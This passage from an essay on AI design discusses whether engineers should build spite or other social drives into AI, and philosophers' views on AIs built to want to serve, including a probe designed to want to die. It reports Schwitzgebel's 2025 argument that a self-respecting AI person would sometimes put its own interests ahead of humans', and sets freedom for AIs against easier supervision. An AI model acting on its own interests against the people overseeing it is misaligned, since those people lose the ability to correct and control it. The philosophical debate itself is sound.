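He suggests engineers might have to include a very low level of spite. This would resemble domestication, which mostly makes a behaviour harder to trigger without removing the motive. But if an AI dealt with a million opponents at once, even a spiteful pleasure too faint to affect a single quarrel could matter.

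Engineers might instead include spite only during training. The AI would then have felt spite and could remember the pattern. But once engineers removed the drive, the AI would have no new experience of its own to keep that memory accurate as its other concepts changed.

Programmers could also leave spite out and search the AI's network for the concept instead. Byrnes doubts that they could write the concept by hand. Listing the emotions is easy, but the AI must also learn how each one relates to faces, remarks and situations.

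Byrnes sees no use in AI alignment for many other social drives, including love, play, loneliness and the wish to be feared. He concedes that leaving them out could be a mistake if a single AI came to shape the whole future, because anything its makers omitted from its values, such as laughter or love, might then be lost for good.

### Minds built to want to serve

Engineers who could choose an AI's drives could build one that enjoyed serving people. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that this can be acceptable even if the AI is a person in the moral sense. He imagines a robot that loves doing laundry. Unlike slaves, who are forced to live against their wishes, this robot gets what it wants by doing the work. Its designers chose its desires, but people don't choose their inborn desires either.

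In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious space probe that deserves as much moral consideration as a human and is designed to want to die on a mission to the Sun. It would die happy, but they think its makers would have wronged it by designing it to value its own life too little. They want designers to give such an AI a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore other values.

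The laundry robot gives up much less than the probe, so someone could accept Petersen's example and still object to the mission. The probe's consent wouldn't answer the objection, since any mind built to want the mission would agree to go. A servant's affection also reveals little about its treatment. The foxes were affectionate, but for years Trut's team covered most of its expenses by selling the pelts of foxes culled from the breeding herd.

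Byrnes suggests that engineers could choose whom an AI admires by using a program that recognises particular people on video. This might make the AI easier to supervise, but a permanent choice would conflict with the freedom that Schwitzgebel and Garza demand.

Schwitzgebel argued in 2025 that an AI person with proper self-respect could not be perfectly safe, because it would sometimes put its own interests ahead of ours. He and Garza would avoid the hardest cases by not building AIs whose moral standing is unclear. The moral standing of an AI with a working copy of the human circuits for pain and affection might well be unclear.
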